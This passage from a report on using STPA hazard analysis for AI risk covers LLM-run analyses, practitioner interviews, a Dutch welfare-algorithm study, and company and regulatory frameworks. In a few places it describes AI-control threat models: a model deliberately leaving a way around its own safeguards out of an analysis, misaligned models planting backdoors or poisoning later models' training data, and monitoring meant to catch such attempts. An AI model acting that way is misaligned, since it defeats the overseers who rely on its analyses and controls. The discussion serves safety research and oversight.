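The tool can also compare the findings of different models. At first it matched two findings only if they had the same label, so it showed total disagreement whenever models used different names. It now compares the wording of the findings, and the researchers checked the results with a second program that compares meaning. The table shows how often GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched when they analysed the tool itself.

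| Type of finding | Matched by words | Matched by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22.2% | 75.2% |
| Constraints | 15.7% | 58.4% |

Comparing words works badly because people and models can describe the same problem in different words. "Release manager delays rollback" and "release manager restores previous version late" share two of eight distinct words, or 25%, which is below the tool's 40% threshold for a match. "Release manager restores safe version" and "release manager restores dangerous version" share four of six, so the tool matches them even though they mean opposite things. Tetteh and colleagues treat the figures from comparing meaning as an upper limit.

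Even true agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct. If three models each judge an entry correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 78% of the time, but this falls to 70% if they all make the same mistakes, even though they then always agree. The two models in the table both come from OpenAI, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

Single runs can also mislead researchers. Tetteh and colleagues first thought that a stronger constitution led models to cover more of the eight principles, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings. GPT-4o's judgments of which principles appeared in the analyses agreed only moderately with the researchers' keyword search (κ = 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No safety engineers scored the analyses, and the researchers consider this the most important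 validation still missing.

Most of these models are far less capable than the best ones of late 2026, which may do much better. Testing language models fairly will be harder than testing people, because a model's training data may include the accident report, whereas the nuclear regulator's staff didn't know about the flaws in the systems they analysed. Researchers would need to test models on systems whose flaws nobody has published.

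### Lists that nobody can check

STPA looks well suited to automation because much of it consists of working through combinations. Tetteh and colleagues think cost limits STPA's use more than doubts about its value do, and their experiments cost only tens of dollars in total. A company that releases a model every few months could afford to redo the analysis for each release.

However, analysis that takes little effort can leave people with more to check. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool, it filled all 156 slots and marked none as "not applicable". Carlucci and colleagues probably listed too few unsafe control actions, but it's unlikely that all 156 of the model's entries deserved attention.

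Suppose a model lists 180 unsafe control actions and writes four scenarios for each. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each of the 720 scenarios needs 120 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work. Under pressure to release, the engineer may just approve them, as reviewers of AI-written code may do. Without probabilities, ranking the scenarios by loss won't help much if most of them lead to death or injury. The analysts of the hiking chatbot had the same problem.

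It would make more sense for people to check the losses and the control structure before the model continues. Both are short, and a mistake in either affects every later step. Engineers could then check every entry connected to the worst losses and a random sample of the rest. If 6 of 30 sampled entries are wrong, about a fifth of the unchecked entries probably are too.

An AI company should be especially careful about having a model analyse the safeguards meant to control it. If the model leaves out a way around them, by mistake or on purpose, it may do so again in three more runs.

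## What practitioners, company policies and rules show about use

Aircraft makers, carmakers and Google use STPA. There is little public evidence that AI developers use it to manage the dangers of their most capable models, and no rule seems to require them to.

### First impressions in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and about five explaining STPA, using a new surgical technique. A ten-minute discussion followed each explanation.

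The participants liked the structure of both methods. Several were pleased that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses, and one praised the "quadrant logic" of the four ways a control action can be unsafe. They were less sure about the control structure. An ethicist warned that analysts would have to choose inadequate proxies for social phenomena. Others wondered how either method would work for a language model with no defined use. One researcher had found it very difficult to get people in machine learning to write down a model of the whole system, which step 2 requires.

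Most of the obstacles participants described were unrelated to STPA. Companies judged product teams on launches, so a risk assessment looked like a delay. Some reviews were optional. When several products used the same dataset, it could be unclear whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking it. The people who found a problem often had no power to fix it. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Participants expected STPA to need more training than FMEA, because many of them already did something like FMEA. They also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would explore it.

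These people knew their companies well, so their account of the obstacles is credible. Their opinions of STPA are much less credible because they had no background in safety engineering, had just heard of the method, and had too little time to discuss loss scenarios properly. In an earlier interview study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools couldn't readily support machine learning.

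No newer survey seems to have asked AI practitioners whether they use STPA. The closest is a Dutch study of officials who use or supervise machine learning. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, asked 12 people at ten public organisations broadly about risks and ways to reduce them. Some answers would fit easily into a control structure. In one case, a citizen kept suffering from wrong decisions until officials from the different organisations met and discovered that one organisation was misreading another's data. One interviewee worried that when several people share responsibility, each assumes that "it will probably be all right".

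The officials said little about setting explicit safety constraints, designing control structures or the tendency of systems to become riskier over time. Delfos and colleagues argue that these topics deserve more attention. They may be right, but the interviews can't establish it. The researchers counted mentions of something systems theory predicts as support for the theory and treated omissions as gaps in the officials' thinking, so only an answer that contradicted the theory could have counted against it.

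### Mapping a welfare algorithm with outsiders

Companies and governments usually choose who takes part in an STPA, and earlier case studies suggest that this choice affects which harms the analysts find. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tried including outsiders when they studied Avola, software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its developers wrote from the law, rather than learning from data, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The city describes Avola in a public register of algorithms.

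Eight people took part in the study: four city employees, two staff members from the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them attended mapping workshops. Each received a large printed map of the system, based mainly on the register, and spent 40 minutes correcting and adding to it, then another 40 discussing it with the others. The researchers merged the six maps into one control structure and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

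The groups added different things to the map. City staff added the politicians who commission the software and approve it after hearing the results of risk assessments. Civil society staff added routes for complaints, such as the data protection authority and the courts, and asked whether the risk assessments applied to the version of Avola now in use. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One said that "our work is more about the human interest", and another pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

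The analysis produced four main scenarios.

| What goes wrong | Where the idea or evidence came from |
|---|---|
| A caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation based on out-of-date records | Ombudsman staff raised the old records; a civil society adviser raised pressure on caseworkers |
| The city handles complaints one by one, so nobody notices a pattern and the developer never fixes the software | Civil society staff's questions; the city's human rights assessment |
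| The ombudsman can't check how the software applies the law | The same assessment, which mentions legal tests but doesn't describe them |
| Campaigners lack the evidence to bring a court case | Complaints about the register; the same assessment, which contains no error rate |

de Troya and colleagues conclude that nobody could have identified these hazards from the register alone. This is convincing, but it is a low bar, because they also had interviews and an internal document. When the human rights assessment asked how the city measured Avola's errors, the answer was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". That may be the most worrying discovery in the study, and the researchers made it by reading the assessment, which the public can't easily get.

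The mapping still helped, because outsiders asked questions that city staff might not have thought to ask. But no caseworkers or benefit claimants took part, so the scenario about caseworkers is based on other people's ideas of how they work. Participants worked only on the control structure, so the researchers settled the list of losses themselves. Some entries also depart from the usual form of an STPA. For example, "Ombudsman unable to respond to citizen complaint" is listed as an unsafe control action, although it describes an outcome rather than a command. The study is better evidence for consulting outsiders than for any advantage of STPA over another method.

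### What AI companies say about their methods

AI companies have been advised to consider STPA since at least 2023, when Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett published *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. The paper reviews ten techniques from other safety-critical industries, including five for analysing risks. STPA is one of those five, and so is bow-tie analysis, which is tree-based. The paper presents the techniques as a sensible start but not enough for catastrophic risks from AI. Carlucci and colleagues later cited it when they set aside tree-based methods, but it suggests ways for AI companies to use bow-ties. It therefore supports trying STPA alongside a tree-based method at least as well as it supports replacing one with the other.

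In 2025, Mylius found no systematic method of hazard analysis in any AI developer's safety framework. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but the finding still holds for the version that took effect in July 2026, which doesn't name STPA, fault trees or any other such method. The policy commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain how the company chose its threat models (the specific ways in which a model might cause a catastrophe), describe the evidence about each model and the safeguards in place, and estimate the risk that remains.

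Anthropic's policy provides for checks on the reasoning in its report. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the chief executive and another senior officer approve it. For the most capable models, an outside reviewer must also judge the rigour of the analysis if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes in its safeguards, which should help reveal the kind of gradual erosion that worries Leveson. Anthropic could add an STPA to this process without changing the policy.

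Anthropic's August 2026 report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. These resemble the loss scenarios of an STPA, but the analysts did not derive them from a control structure. The case that no important pathway is missing rests largely on staff having thought carefully about the problem.

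Part of the report's argument is structured like an event tree. If a model tried to cause reversible harm inside the company, it would probably try more than once. Some attempts would happen where the company was monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then limit the damage. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656).

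An STPA could add most to the last step, because analysts would have to establish who can stop the model, what those people would need to know and how long they would take. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff had detected a problem but let the test continue.

The evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind is older. Mylius cited a 2024 document for OpenAI, which issued the second version of its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind issued its third version on 22 September 2025, less than three weeks after the date on Mylius's paper. (Both release dates are from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).) In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and still described tests and assurance of the model itself as the dominant approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had therefore probably not adopted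 STPA publicly by then, though the evidence is weaker than it is for Anthropic. Google uses STPA to prevent outages, but a different part of the company may assess dangerous capabilities in a different way. Any of the three companies may also use a method that it hasn't published.

### The European code and California's law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers one way to meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risk", which means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The term has no particular connection with systems theory.

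Developers that sign the Code commit to "following a structured process to identify the systemic risks stemming from the model" and to writing scenarios for each risk. They must then analyse each risk, which includes modelling it with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" and, as a separate task, estimating it.

This wording doesn't require STPA. A developer could choose a different method and argue that it was equally advanced, and a regulator who disagreed would have to explain why. STPA's loss scenarios would be a natural way to meet the requirement for scenarios, but the developer would need an additional method to estimate the risk.

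California's SB 53 is even less prescriptive. It requires frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, but Anthropic, which endorsed the law, notes that it preserves developers' flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

### Standards for cars, aircraft and AI

Industries with a longer history of dangerous products rely on more detailed guidance. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), each safety-critical sector has its own risk management standards. Some of the vehicle standards include STPA. SAE J3187, from the engineering association SAE, recommends ways to apply it to safety-critical systems in cars. ISO 21448 covers driving functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, for example because a camera misreads a scene. It offers STPA as one possible method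 and includes some guidance on machine learning.

That guidance helps an engineer whose neural network has to recognise pedestrians. It is much less useful to a company whose model can write code, advise patients and run experiments, because nobody can list all the situations in which people will use that model. In 2024, the experts in the FAA's evaluation were still recommending official guidance on STPA in aviation.

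General-purpose AI has no established risk management standard, according to Carlucci and colleagues. They add that even IEC 63187, a standard in development that takes a modern approach to risk, would not fully deal with the most advanced systems. The cross-industry STPA standard doesn't fill this gap, because it covers how to do an STPA properly but not whether an AI company should do one.

### Whether STPA counts as state of the art

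A developer could make a respectable case for using STPA under the European Code. Engineers have used it for years in aviation, cars, rail and defence, often on software that interacts with people. Safety researchers have repeatedly proposed it for AI. Heidy Khlaaf, for instance, recommended it in 2023 for studying behaviour that emerges when subsystems interact. Published examples, including those by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues, now apply it to AI agents inside a developer.

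Experience with STPA in aircraft may not carry over to AI. There is still no controlled test of STPA on a general-purpose model, and the published examples rest on public documents or invented companies. A regulator could reasonably call the method promising but decline to treat it as the standard that others must match. STPA also doesn't estimate likelihood, though this weakness is less serious because the Code has a separate step for estimating risk.

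STPA probably has a stronger claim to be state of the art for loss of control than for cyberattacks that people carry out with the help of AI. For cyberattacks, analysts already have a standard catalogue of the steps in an attack and years of data on real attackers, so they can give each step a probability and combine the results. A developer that used only STPA for cyberattacks would be ignoring useful data. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this probabilistic method breaks down for loss of control, because there is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophic case to learn from and no mature test of what a model is inclined to do.

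Requiring every developer to use STPA would be premature on this evidence. Regulators could instead require each developer to name the method it used to search for hazards, explain why it chose that method and show an outside reviewer the results. A developer that relied on workshops and expert discussion would then have to defend that choice.
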